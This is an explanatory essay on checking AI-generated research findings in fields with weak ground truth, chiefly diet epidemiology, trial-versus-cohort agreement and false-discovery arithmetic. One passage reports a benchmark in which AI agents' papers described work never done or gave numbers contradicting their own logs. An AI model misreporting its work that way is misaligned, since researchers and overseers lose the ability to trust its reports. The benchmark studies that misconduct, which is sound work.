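# Verifying AI-Generated Findings Where Ground Truth Is Weak

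## What it means for a field to have weak ground truth

Ground truth is an independent answer that people can check a claim against. A weather forecaster gets one every day, but a researcher who studies the long-term effects of diet may wait twenty years for one or never get one. The problem is old, but it matters more now that AI systems do some of the research. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes scientists who already use language models to write analysis code, propose hypotheses and draw conclusions from data. An AI analyst is a language-model agent that takes a dataset and a question, writes and runs its own code, and reports a conclusion.

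Suppose an AI analyzes the health records of 100,000 adults and reports that drinking two glasses of fruit juice a day raises the risk of type 2 diabetes by 20%. Its code runs and its graphs look sensible. What would show that the claim is right?

If the claim were a theorem, it would be easy to verify. Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language against a small set of logical rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and people do make mistakes there, but this requires reading the definitions carefully, not reworking the proof.

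Software comes close to having strong ground truth. A programmer who writes a function to sort lists can run it on ten thousand lists and compare the output with the correct order. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include, so a function can pass them all and still contain a bug. But most failures show up within seconds and with little effort, and running the test again gives the same result.

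For the juice claim, the nearest equivalent is an experiment that follows many thousands of people for about ten years after half of them give up juice. An AI analyst can produce too many claims in an afternoon for researchers to test each one this way.

### Where a number like 20% comes from

The juice figure comes from an observational study, in which researchers record what people do and what happens to them, without intervening. The 100,000 adults are a cohort, a group that researchers follow over time. Suppose 20,000 of them drink two glasses a day, and after ten years 1,200 of those (6%) have diabetes, compared with 4,000 (5%) of the other 80,000. Dividing the first risk by the second gives a risk ratio of 1.20, which is the "20% higher risk". It amounts to one extra case per hundred juice drinkers over a decade.

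If the two groups really had the same risk, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance (the p-value) would be far below one in a million. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.13 to 1.28. If the statistical model is right, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies.

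That proviso matters because both numbers account only for chance. The bigger worry is confounding, a difference between the compared groups, other than the exposure, that also affects the outcome. Suppose juice has no effect on diabetes, but inactive people have an 8% risk of the disease and active people have a 4% risk. If half of the juice drinkers are inactive, their average risk is 6%. If only a quarter of the others are inactive, their average risk is 5%. The difference in exercise alone produces the same risk ratio of 1.20, with the same interval and the same tiny p-value. An analyst with data on exercise can adjust for it, in effect by comparing people who are equally active, but the effects of unrecorded confounders remain in the result.

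A randomised trial assigns people to groups by lot, so exercise habits balance out on average, as do habits that nobody thought to measure. This is why a good trial is the closest thing to ground truth that medicine has. But detecting a small difference in risk can take a very large trial. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To have 80% power to tell a 6% risk from a 5% risk, at the conventional threshold of p below 0.05, a trial needs about 8,200 people in each group for ten years, all following their instructions. If half of the people told to give up juice keep drinking it, the difference shrinks to half a percentage point and the trial needs about 34,000 people in each group. A trial with only 1,000 in each group would detect the original one-point difference about one time in six, so failing to find a difference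 would be very weak evidence that none exists.

Even a perfect trial answers only the question it was designed to answer. An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. "Juice raises the risk" does not specify one because it leaves out what juice is being compared with. Juice might look harmful compared with water but not with cola. One usable estimand would be the ten-year risk of diabetes if every adult in the population drank two glasses of juice a day, divided by the risk if they all drank the same amount of water.

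### Five features of weak ground truth

A field has weak ground truth when independent checks on its typical claims are slow, expensive, noisy, available only through proxies, or never available. A field can have one of these problems without the others, and distinguishing them helps because their remedies differ. For example, more money can pay for a bigger trial but can't shorten a ten-year wait for results.

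Nuclear waste storage is an extreme example of delayed ground truth. Sweden and Finland plan to bury spent fuel in copper canisters that must hold for 100,000 years. Chemists can test copper for corrosion cheaply and often, but no one involved will live long enough to find out whether the canisters hold for that long.

The main difficulty in particle physics has been cost. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists needed the Large Hadron Collider, which cost billions of dollars, to detect it in 2012. Once the collider was running, they had a clear answer within about three years.

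In investing, ground truth is weak because returns are noisy, even though share prices are available instantly, cost almost nothing to obtain, and are accurate to the penny. If a fund manager truly beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, but that margin typically varies by 10 points from one year to the next, it would take about a century of results to separate the manager's skill from luck by the usual statistical standard.

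A proxy is what researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, and it can mislead them. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the beats, but when researchers counted deaths in a randomised trial in 1989, they found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with a placebo.

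Some experiments are unethical or impossible to run. No ethics board would let researchers feed lead to toddlers to measure its effect on their intelligence, so what scientists know about that effect comes from children who had already been exposed to it. Economists cannot rerun the 2008 financial crisis with a different central bank.

Diet research has all five to some degree, as its trials and cohort studies show. But calling a field's ground truth weak describes its typical claims, not all of them. For example, the claim that vitamin C cures scurvy is also about diet, but it is easy to check because patients improve within days.

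### What weak ground truth is not

How hard an answer is to produce is separate from how hard it is to check. Finding the two prime factors of a 250-digit number can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can check a proposed answer with a single multiplication. A competent student could produce the 1.20 in the juice analysis in an hour, but checking it would take at least a decade.

A field could define every term precisely and still have no way to check its answers. "Fruit juice is unhealthy" is vague, and a careful estimand fixes that, but testing the sharper claim still takes the same trial of 16,000 people. Vagueness does make the problem worse, because a claim with no fixed estimand can be reconciled with almost any result.

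A field can have plenty of data and still have weak ground truth. In the version of the cohort where juice does nothing and inactivity explains the whole gap, the true ratio is 1.00. Increasing the sample from 100,000 people to a million narrows the confidence interval from 1.13–1.28 to about 1.18–1.22, so more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A field can also get by on very little data if the check is good. Edmond Halley correctly predicted from three past appearances that a comet would return around the end of 1758.

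### A middle case: 950 agents and a strange stretch of DNA

Much of what AI systems now report falls between the Lean proof and the juice claim. Protein design is fairly near the strong end. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude models to design proteins meant to bind to 15 chosen targets, with outside evaluators involved in the testing. Laboratory validation takes weeks, far longer than a software test, but it does produce an answer.

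Anthropic's most disputed result is harder to classify. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 23 September 2026) introduced a new biology laboratory in which AI agents search DNA data and propose hypotheses, which are then tested by experiment. The agents' task was to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, used 949 agent sessions (described in headlines as "950 agents"), and produced 19 reports for people to read.

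One AI agent, reading raw phage DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern looked a little like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's team named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

What test confirmed it? That depends on which claim one has in mind, because the announcement bundled several together.

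Anyone who has the sequence can confirm that the repeats exist by counting them. Whether they do anything inside a virus is a further question, which Anthropic's scientists tested by looking for RNA. If the phage uses the array, RNA copies of it should turn up. Constantin reports that laboratory tests found that the array gives rise to a set of distinct short RNAs, and that in published data from a *Staphylococcus* phage these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint behind the announcement, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say this suggests that a repertoire of separate RNAs directs the enzyme. Their caution is warranted, because heavy production of the RNAs is good evidence that the array matters to the phage but doesn't show what the array is for. At that point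 the team had not shown that the enzyme was active, or that it worked on those RNAs.

Part of that gap closed within two months. *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), a post by the computational biologist Keith Robison on the blog Omics! Omics!, reports that Ginkgo Cloud Lab, a commercial laboratory service, found several of the predicted enzymes to be active. The tests cost about $14,000 at catalogue prices. Robison works for Ginkgo, and the post is partly an advertisement, but a sceptic can order the same tests again from the catalogue.

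What the system does for the phage was still unknown. Ground truth is weaker for this question because there is no standard assay for "function" when nobody knows which function to look for. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who called the results preliminary and noted that they "don't demonstrate gene editing". Other biologists were angrier. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. Robison mentions critics who faulted Anthropic for giving no experimental evidence at all. That criticism goes too far, because the RNA measurements are evidence, but they support a smaller claim than a comparison with CRISPR suggests.

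Even the claim that the work was new was hard to check. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished doctoral work, drafts of which he kept in a private Claude account, described the same patterns. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations with the model. Recul points out that outsiders cannot yet compare the two bodies of work. The announcement therefore contained one claim that a reader could check in minutes, another that cost $14,000 to check, and at least one that outsiders could not settle.

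### Three questions that people run together

Someone who calls an AI-generated finding "unverified" might mean that no one has checked whether the AI did the analysis it reports, whether other reasonable analyses would agree, or whether the claim is true. These checks are very different, and replication researchers have names for some of them.

Even when nobody knows whether a finding is true, a reviewer can usually tell from the code and logs whether the analyst did the work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on research problems with no answer key. Scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, along with the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Each agent attempted all 15, and the submissions were graded on honesty, completeness and whether they met the scientist's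 conditions. None of the 135 submissions passed on all three counts, and 114 failed on honesty alone, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own logs.

A single bad item was enough to fail a submission, so the 114 failed submissions were not necessarily fabricated wholesale. The judge was GPT-6-Astra, an AI model that also had the best honesty score among the agents tested, with 11 passes out of 15. This is a reason to treat the ranking with caution, but it casts less doubt on the overall picture, since the other eight agents had only ten passes between them. The test could not show that a paper that passed was correct, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it could.

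Suppose this kind of audit confirms that, for the juice analysis, the AI analyst ran exactly the code it described on the data it described. Another analyst might still get a different number, most obviously by treating body weight differently. One reason to adjust for weight is that heavier people have more diabetes. But if juice causes diabetes partly by making people heavier, adjusting for weight removes some of the effect under study. Both choices are defensible, but they estimate different quantities. Running the analysis both ways shows how much the result depends on that choice.

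Agreement between the two would be only partly reassuring. If the cohort's records omit exercise, every analysis that uses them will be confounded in the same way, and a hundred analysts could agree on 1.20 while the true ratio is 1.00. Conversely, a sloppy analysis, or one with invented numbers, can reach a conclusion that later turns out to be true.

The time and number of people required vary just as much. An auditor with the logs might need an afternoon to check whether the AI analyst did what it reported. A rival analysis of the same records might take a person a week, and another AI analyst much less. Finding out whether juice causes diabetes still takes 16,000 people and ten years.

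## Why findings about diet are hard to confirm

Trials on the scale that the juice question needs are rare, so most claims about diet and chronic disease rest on cohort studies. Researchers running a cohort study first have to find out what thousands of people eat, but they can't observe every meal for ten years.

### Asking people what they eat

Most large cohorts use a food-frequency questionnaire, in which participants mark how often they ate each food on a fixed list, usually over the past year. It is cheap and captures habits, but it depends on memory and misses any food that isn't on the list. In a 24-hour recall, a trained interviewer asks the participant about everything they ate the day before. This gives far more detail, but only about one day, which may not be typical.

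Neither method is very accurate. Even Satija, Yu and colleagues (2015), who defend the field against its critics in *Understanding Nutritional Epidemiology and Its Role in Policy*, put the typical correlation between a questionnaire and a more careful reference method at 0.4 to 0.7 for a single food or nutrient, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For total calories, an improved version of the 24-hour recall correlated with a laboratory measure of energy burned at only 0.32 in men and 0.25 in women. Blood and urine tests don't rely on memory, but researchers have established them for only a few parts of the diet (Huang, 2018).

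If the errors are purely random, they pull the risk ratio between high and low consumers towards 1.00. Suppose the fifth of people who eat the most of some food truly have 1.5 times the risk of the fifth who eat the least. Under the simplest model of random error, the logarithm of that ratio shrinks in proportion to the questionnaire's correlation with true intake. With a correlation of 0.5, researchers would see a ratio of about 1.22.

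Other errors can push the result in either direction. If people at high risk of diabetes under-report sweets more than everyone else does, sweets will look safer than they are.

Errors in measuring a confounder are worse, because they can make an effect appear where none exists. In the version of the juice cohort where juice has no effect, half of the juice drinkers are inactive, compared with a quarter of the others. An analyst adjusts for exercise, but three in ten inactive people have described themselves as active. Among the people who say they are active, juice drinkers have a 4.9% risk of diabetes and the others 4.4%, a ratio of 1.13 even though the analyst adjusted for the right variable.

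### What else differs between people who eat differently

Exercise is one of many such differences. Satija and colleagues describe an analysis of 29,124 American adults in which richer and better-educated people ate better diets, and the gap widened between 1999 and 2010. Smokers tend to eat less fruit and fewer vegetables. *Phytochemicals in Cancer Treatment and Cancer Prevention*, a review, describes pooled studies in which people who consumed more carotenoids, the pigments in carrots and tomatoes, had less lung cancer, but only among current smokers. Carotenoids may protect people only while they smoke, but confounding would produce the same pattern if the heaviest smokers also ate the fewest vegetables.

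The effect of a single food is also hard to isolate, because someone who eats less of one thing usually eats more of another. Satija and colleagues argue that replacing saturated fat with carbohydrate barely changes the risk of heart disease, while replacing it with polyunsaturated fat lowers the risk substantially. Two sound studies of eating less saturated fat could therefore disagree because their participants replaced it with different foods.

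### NHANES and UK Biobank

Automated searches for links between diet and health draw mostly on two datasets. One is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey of about 5,000 people a year, chosen to represent the population. Staff interview them, examine them and take blood samples, and anyone can download most of the results for free. Participants report what they ate and drank over the previous 24 hours, and since 2002 they have done this twice instead of once. Two days is still a very small sample of somebody's diet. Most of the health measurements are taken at about the same time as these reports, so an illness linked to a diet may have changed the diet rather than resulted from it. Researchers can link participants to later death records, which helps with some questions.

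UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 British volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health records since. Researchers have to apply for access to the data. The volunteers answered a short set of questions about food, and about 210,000 of them later completed at least one online recall of what they had eaten in the previous 24 hours. Researchers also use the volunteers' genetic data for Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited variants as if they were randomly assigned. Only about one in eighteen of the people invited took part, and they were healthier and smoked less than the average Briton.

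Both datasets offer thousands of variables in a tidy format, which is ideal for an AI analyst and has already helped produce a great many formulaic NHANES papers. However, a bigger or faster search does not make the dietary recalls more accurate.

Researchers disagree about how inaccurate the recalls are. Edward Archer and colleagues compared the calories that NHANES participants reported with the energy their bodies would need at rest, found many of the reports implausibly low, and concluded that policymakers should disregard the data. Satija and colleagues reply that a single day's recall will always produce many extreme values, and that analysts mostly study the composition of a diet after adjusting for total calories. Relying on a single day explains the extremes but not why the reports are too low on average. Satija and colleagues attribute that to forgotten foods, misjudged portions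 and a wish to look good. Archer, Lavie and Hill go further in *The Failure to Measure Dietary Intake Engendered a Fictional Discourse* (2018) and deny that such reports measure diet at all. That is hard to reconcile with correlations of 0.4 to 0.7, which are poor but well above zero.

### The case for radical reform

The best-known attack on the field came from John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford. His 2018 paper, *The Challenge of Reforming Nutritional Epidemiologic Research*, took published links between foods and death rates at face value and converted them into years of life. For someone with a life expectancy of 80, eating 12 hazelnuts a day would add 12 years, as would drinking three cups of coffee a day. A daily mandarin orange would add five years. A daily egg would take away six years, and two slices of bacon a day would take away ten, a worse effect than that of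 smoking.

Ioannidis concludes that these figures mostly reflect the accumulated bias in the research. Defenders of the field sometimes answer that random measurement error makes the published effects smaller than the true ones. Ioannidis points out that the hazelnuts would then add 20 to 30 years to a person's life.

The conversion assumes that each association is causal and lasts a lifetime, which a careful epidemiologist would not claim. But many authors use causal language, and the arithmetic shows that their estimates can't all be taken at face value. Ioannidis also blames selective reporting. Some large cohorts have each produced more than 1,000 papers, so readers see one plausible association at a time and never the full set. His remedies include opening cohort data to independent analysts, publishing results for all measured foods together, and running some more large trials.

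### Beta-carotene and vitamin E

Part of his case is that trials have contradicted many promising findings about single nutrients. The most notorious example is beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The Benefits and Risks of Certain Dietary Carotenoids* cites nine major studies comparing lung cancer patients with other people. In all nine, people who ate more carotenoids had a lower risk of lung cancer. In pooled cohort studies, people with the most beta-carotene in their blood had a 31% lower risk of death than those with the least (risk ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.80).

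Then researchers gave people the pills. USPSTF's *Vitamin, Mineral, and Multivitamin Supplementation to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Cancer* (2022), the advice of an independent US panel on preventive medicine, describes two trials in smokers and people exposed to asbestos. Beta-carotene raised the risk of lung cancer by 18% in one, and beta-carotene with vitamin A raised it by 28% in the other. Across six trials with 112,820 participants, the odds ratio for death was 1.06 (1.00 to 1.12), so the pills were at best useless. (For outcomes this uncommon, an odds ratio is close to a risk ratio.)

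The two trials that found harm tested beta-carotene supplements, not a diet rich in carrots. *Carotenoids and Markers of Oxidative Stress in Human Observational Studies* reports that the supplements raised blood levels to about ten times what a normal diet produces. The trials therefore don't show that carrots are dangerous, but anyone who had given smokers beta-carotene because of the earlier studies would have caused some of them to get cancer.

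This objection is much weaker for vitamin E. In the Nurses' Health Study, a cohort of more than 87,000 American women, the fifth with the highest intake had a risk ratio for coronary disease of 0.66 (0.50 to 0.87) over eight years. *Plasma and Dietary Antioxidant Status as Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors* explains that the association came from supplements, not food. Women who had taken supplements for more than two years had a 41% lower risk. The later trials also used supplements, and in four of them, with 62,136 participants, the pooled odds ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.96 (0.90 to 1.04). These results are compatible with a small benefit, but not with a reduction of about a third. A likely explanation for the difference is that women who took vitamins for years in the 1980s also looked after themselves in other ways.

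*Implausible results in human nutrition research* (Ioannidis, 2013) cites a review in which none of 52 observational claims held up when researchers later tested them in randomised trials.

### The reply from nutritional epidemiologists

Walter Willett and Frank Hu of Harvard, who co-wrote the 2015 defence with Satija and colleagues, answered Ioannidis in 2018. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Willett accepted that diet measurements contain errors but said they are still useful: "your study doesn't depend on perfect measurement". Researchers can repeat measurements, correct for known errors and check whether other cohorts give the same result.

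Satija and colleagues argue that a drug trial is a poor model for research on diet. Participants know what they are eating, and 30% to 40% of them drop out of weight-loss trials within a year. In the Women's Health Initiative, a very expensive American trial, most of the women assigned to a low-fat diet failed to reach the target over eight years, and their blood fats barely differed from the comparison group's. The trial's failure to find a benefit is therefore weak evidence about what a low-fat diet would do for someone who kept to it. Hardly anybody thinks smoking is safe, even though randomised trials of quitting have also failed to show fewer deaths, probably because people relapsed and follow-up was too short.

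This is a good argument about whole diets but a weaker one about vitamin pills, because participants can take the pills daily without knowing whether they have the placebo.

Even a diet trial that finds a benefit can later turn out to be flawed. Satija and colleagues praised a Spanish trial of 7,447 people in which a Mediterranean diet beat a low-fat diet at preventing cardiovascular disease. The investigators later retracted and republished their paper because parts of the randomisation had gone wrong. Their new analysis gave similar results, but Ioannidis argues that the study no longer counts as a randomised trial.

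The field's defenders can also point to successes. In the 1970s and 1980s, observational studies linked low folate, a B vitamin, to neural tube defects, serious malformations of the brain and spine. Randomised trials of folic acid confirmed the link. By 1998 the United States required folic acid to be added to grain products, and Satija and colleagues credit this with a 19% fall in these defects within five years. The research succeeded largely because the ground truth was unusually good, since a pregnancy lasts nine months and doctors can see the defect at birth.

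Trans fats, which manufacturers made by hardening vegetable oil, are a better test of what cohorts can do because the case against them did not depend on a trial that counted heart attacks. Short feeding experiments showed that trans fats raise LDL cholesterol and lower HDL cholesterol, and cohort studies then linked them to heart disease. In pooled data, getting 2% of calories from trans fats instead of carbohydrates was associated with a 29% higher risk (11% to 49%). In its summary of Hu and Willett's reply, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health also gives trans fats as an example of research that changed policy. This claim was stronger than the one about vitamin E because the experiments and the cohorts had different weaknesses but both indicated harm.

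The dispute continues. In *Challenges, advances and future directions in nutritional epidemiology*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) list folic acid and trans fats among the field's landmark achievements but still count diet measurement and causal inference among its unsolved problems. *The Appearance of Validity in Nutrition Science*, a critique from the same year, faults researchers more for overinterpreting their results than for how they run their analyses.

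### Sixty-four matched pairs

Selected examples can make trials and cohort studies seem to agree or disagree. A fairer test is to collect many questions that both a trial and a cohort study have addressed and see how often the answers match. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 such pairs, covering more than four million participants.

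For each question, the researchers took the trial with the longest follow-up and found the cohort study closest to it in population, diet, comparison and outcome. They excluded mismatches, such as a trial of vitamin C pills and a cohort study of vitamin C from food. Even so, they rated only 13 of the 64 pairs as "more or less identical". Another 46 were similar, and five were only broadly similar. Forty of the pairs concerned vitamins, minerals or other micronutrients, and only six concerned particular foods.

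For the 54 pairs with a yes-or-no outcome, such as cancer or death, the researchers divided the trial's risk ratio by the cohort's. A result of 1.00 means the two agree exactly. The pooled figure was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.10. On average, then, the cohorts' risk ratios were neither higher nor lower than the trials', which counts in the field's favour.

The results agreed much less closely within individual pairs. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the ratio for a new pair would probably fall, ran from 0.64 to 1.56. In nine of the 54 pairs, the trial and the cohort differed by more than chance would easily explain. Their results were in the same direction in 32 of the 54.

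The trial and the cohort agreed in direction in 32 of the 54 pairs, about as many as expected by chance. The risk ratio was below 1.00 in 38 of the trials and 40 of the cohorts, so pairing them at random would also produce about 32 agreements. The count therefore can't be used as evidence that the cohorts got the direction right. It doesn't prove that they were uninformative either, because when a nutrient has almost no effect, as seems to be true of vitamin C and prostate cancer, each study's direction is close to a coin toss.

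Stadelmaier and colleagues are more positive. They add ten pairs with continuous outcomes, such as body weight, and count 53 of the resulting 64 as in high agreement. In most of these 53, the difference was not statistically significant, which happens easily when the trial is small. The median trial had 2,342 participants, only slightly more than the juice trial that would detect a real effect one time in six.

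The quality of the studies doesn't predict which pairs agree either. Stadelmaier and colleagues judged just over half of the cohorts to be at high or very high risk of bias, mostly because they had not properly controlled for confounders. In the six pairs that matched one of the best trials with a better cohort, the trial's risk ratio was on average 27% higher than the cohort's (1% lower to 64% higher). In the ten pairs that matched one of the best trials with a worse cohort, the average difference was zero. With so few pairs, the contrast between the two groups may well be noise.

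### What average agreement says about one claim

Suppose an AI analyst finds in a cohort that people who eat a certain food have a risk ratio of 0.85 for heart disease. What would a good trial find? If this claim is like the matched pairs, one can multiply 0.85 by each end of the prediction interval:

0.85 × 0.64 = 0.54

0.85 × 1.56 = 1.33

So the true effect in a trial could plausibly be anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 33% increase. Allowing for the cohort's own sampling error would widen this range. Values near the middle are more likely than those at the ends, and if the spread follows a normal curve, the trial effect would be below 1.00 about three times in four, which is useful information but falls well short of confirmation. For the whole range to stay below 1.00, the cohort would need a risk ratio under 0.64, and few foods come close to that. For the juice result of 1.20,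 the range is 0.77 to 1.87.

The average of 1.00 doesn't narrow this range, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one cohort makes a food look 50% riskier than a trial would, and another makes a different food look a third less risky, the two average out to perfect agreement even though both are badly wrong.

*Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues, 2024) found similar cancelling when it repeated the same group's earlier comparison on a new sample. Each pair compared all the trials in a systematic review with all the cohorts in the same review. Across 66 pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled ratio was 1.04 (0.99 to 1.10). The prediction interval was narrower, from 0.77 to 1.41, perhaps because combining studies averages out some of the differences between them. With that interval, the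 cohort's 0.85 would become a range of 0.65 to 1.20.

When the cohorts suggested a benefit, the trials' risk ratios were 10% higher on average. When the cohorts suggested no effect or harm, they were 12% lower, although that figure rests on 12 pairs and its interval just includes no difference. In both cases, the trial results were closer to no effect than the cohort results. Some of this shift occurs whenever results are selected by their direction, because chance contributed to that direction. But AI analysts and journals select results this way too, so a striking cohort finding is likely to shrink when tested in a trial.

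The 2024 study also applied a stricter definition of agreement. A pair counted only if the trials and the cohorts both found a significant effect in the same direction, or if neither did and both were precise enough to rule out a large one. Of the 79 pairs, 15 met this definition. Many of the others failed because the evidence was too imprecise to confirm a finding, not because the trials contradicted the cohorts.

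### Grading the evidence on red meat

If most claims about diet will never get a decisive trial, we could instead grade them by the smallest effect the existing studies support. Lescinsky, Afshin and colleagues (2022) do this in *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat*, using a method called Burden of Proof. They gathered 55 reports, almost all from cohort studies, on beef, lamb, pork and similar meat without preservatives.

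For each disease, the researchers fitted a curve of risk against daily intake, basing its shape on the data instead of assuming that each extra 100 grams multiplies the risk by the same amount. They trimmed outlying results and checked whether features of the studies' design had skewed the rest. Then they widened the uncertainty intervals to reflect how much the studies' results differed. Ordinary reviews often skip this step, which is one reason their intervals look so narrow.

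They take the edge of this wider band closest to "no effect", which is the 5th percentile if the meat looks harmful and the 95th if it looks protective. They average this edge over the usual range of intakes to get the conservative estimate, which they convert into stars. A harmful food gets two stars if the conservative estimate is an increase in risk of up to about 15%, three stars up to about 50%, and five stars above about 85%. One star means the conservative estimate crosses 1.00, so the evidence is compatible with no association.

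| Disease | Risk ratio at 100 g a day (95% interval) | Conservative estimate | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 1.37 (1.01 to 1.78) | 1.06 | 2 |
| Breast cancer | 1.26 (0.98 to 1.56) | 1.03 | 2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.23 (0.96 to 1.52) | 1.01 | 2 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 1.12 (0.99 to 1.25) | 1.01 | 2 |
| Ischaemic stroke (blocked artery) | 1.15 (0.93 to 1.40) | 0.98 | 1 |
| Haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding) | 0.87 (0.56 to 1.35) | 1.14 | 1 |

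For colorectal cancer, a headline 37% increase in risk becomes "at least 6%". The intake with the lowest overall risk was zero, but the uncertainty interval ran from zero to 200 grams a day, which covers nearly every recommended intake. An earlier Global Burden of Disease study had attributed 896,000 deaths in 2019 to unprocessed red meat, which is difficult to defend on two-star evidence.

A low grade doesn't mean red meat is safe. Lescinsky and colleagues point out that a weak effect on a common disease can matter more than a strong effect on a rare one, so a government might reasonably act on a two-star finding. The grades also depend on choices such as how many outliers to trim. But specification curves, which rerun an analysis in many defensible ways, can show how much such choices matter.

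The method's bigger limitation is that it is conservative only about disagreement between studies. Lescinsky and colleagues found no randomised trials of red meat and chronic disease, and they acknowledge that confounding may remain in the cohorts. If heavy meat eaters in every cohort smoke more than they report, the studies will all be wrong in the same direction, and the more closely they agree, the more stars the method will give the link between red meat and disease.

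## How automated search multiplies false findings

The red meat review at least began with a food that people had some reason to suspect. Without any such reason, an AI analyst can take a dataset with hundreds of foods, nutrients and diagnoses, test every pair in an afternoon, and write up the positive results. How many of those write-ups are true depends heavily on the share of tested pairs that have a real association, which p-values don't measure.

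### The chance that a positive finding is true

Suppose an AI analyst tests 10,000 food-disease pairs, of which 100 are really related. With 50% power, it detects 50 of them at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Chance also puts 5% of the 9,900 unrelated pairs below the threshold, producing 495 false findings. The analyst therefore reports 545 findings, of which about 9% are true. This happens even if its code is perfect and its data are free of confounding.

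Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the general formula. Let R be the number of real relationships for every unrelated pair (here 100 ÷ 9,900, or about 0.01), and let α be the threshold. For each unrelated pair, the search produces on average α false findings and power × R true ones. The probability that a finding is true is therefore

power × R ÷ (power × R + α)

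A finding is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than α, where R is the ratio of real to null relationships among the pairs tested and α is the significance threshold. With 50% power and a threshold of 0.05, more than one in every eleven tested pairs would need to have a real relationship.

Ioannidis then added a term for bias, u, which is the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as findings anyway. They might do this by p-hacking, redefining the disease, or dropping inconvenient participants. In the formula, power becomes power + u(1 − power), and α becomes α + u(1 − α). If u is 0.2, a fifth of the 50 real pairs that the search missed become findings, which raises the number of true findings to 60. A fifth of the 9,405 correct negatives also become findings, which raises the number of false ones to 2,376. Only 2.5% of the findings are now true,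 so the search has added very little to the 1% chance that a pair picked at random is real.

Larger studies can't solve this problem. Even with perfect power and no chance errors, the same bias would produce 100 true findings and 1,980 false ones, so only 4.8% would be true. Most findings can be true only if bias is below R, which is about 0.01 in this search.

### Objections to the formula

The formula is simple arithmetic, so critics have mostly challenged the inputs Ioannidis chose. He estimated that a finding from a good randomised trial is true 85% of the time, and one from a large exploratory study in epidemiology about 20% of the time. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, pointed out that the only designs whose findings came out more than 50% likely to be true were those he had given at least a 50% chance beforehand.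 They accept that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they say his argument is partly circular and does not prove that most published findings are false.

They also objected that the calculation counts only whether a result is significant, even though p = 0.001 is much stronger evidence than p = 0.04. If the AI analyst lowered its threshold to 0.001 in the same data, it would report about nine true findings and ten false ones, so nearly half would be true. Ioannidis replied in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007) that the formula accepts any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

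The bias term is harder to defend because it turns the same fifth of negatives into findings however strict the threshold is. That is implausible for p-hacking, since getting a p-value from 0.08 to 0.04 takes much less effort than getting it to 0.0005. It is more plausible for confounding, which can produce a p-value below any threshold if the sample is large enough.

Another dispute is whether findings become less reliable as more teams study the same question, as Ioannidis argued. Suppose ten teams each run the 10,000 tests on their own data. At least one team will get a positive result for nearly all of the 100 real pairs, but also for about 3,970 of the unrelated ones, so only 2.5% of the pairs with a positive result are real. Goodman and Greenland replied that the reliability of each study has not changed, and they are right, since 9% of each team's findings are still true. The 2.5%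 figure applies to a reader who hears about a pair whenever any team gets a positive result, but never hears about the other nine teams' results.

When readers can see all the results, having more teams makes findings more reliable. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication raises the chance that a finding is true. If someone retests the original 545 findings on new data with the same power and threshold, about 25 true and 25 false ones survive. But if both rounds have a bias of 0.2, 36 true and 570 false findings survive, so only 6% of them are true even after replication.

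Real effects also vary in size, and few are exactly zero. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated research with a continuous range of effects and counted an effect as real if it exceeded a minimum size. For a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, 17% to 20% of findings were true, depending on the assumed distribution of effects. The objection is therefore correct but changes Ioannidis's estimate little, provided one accepts his other assumptions.

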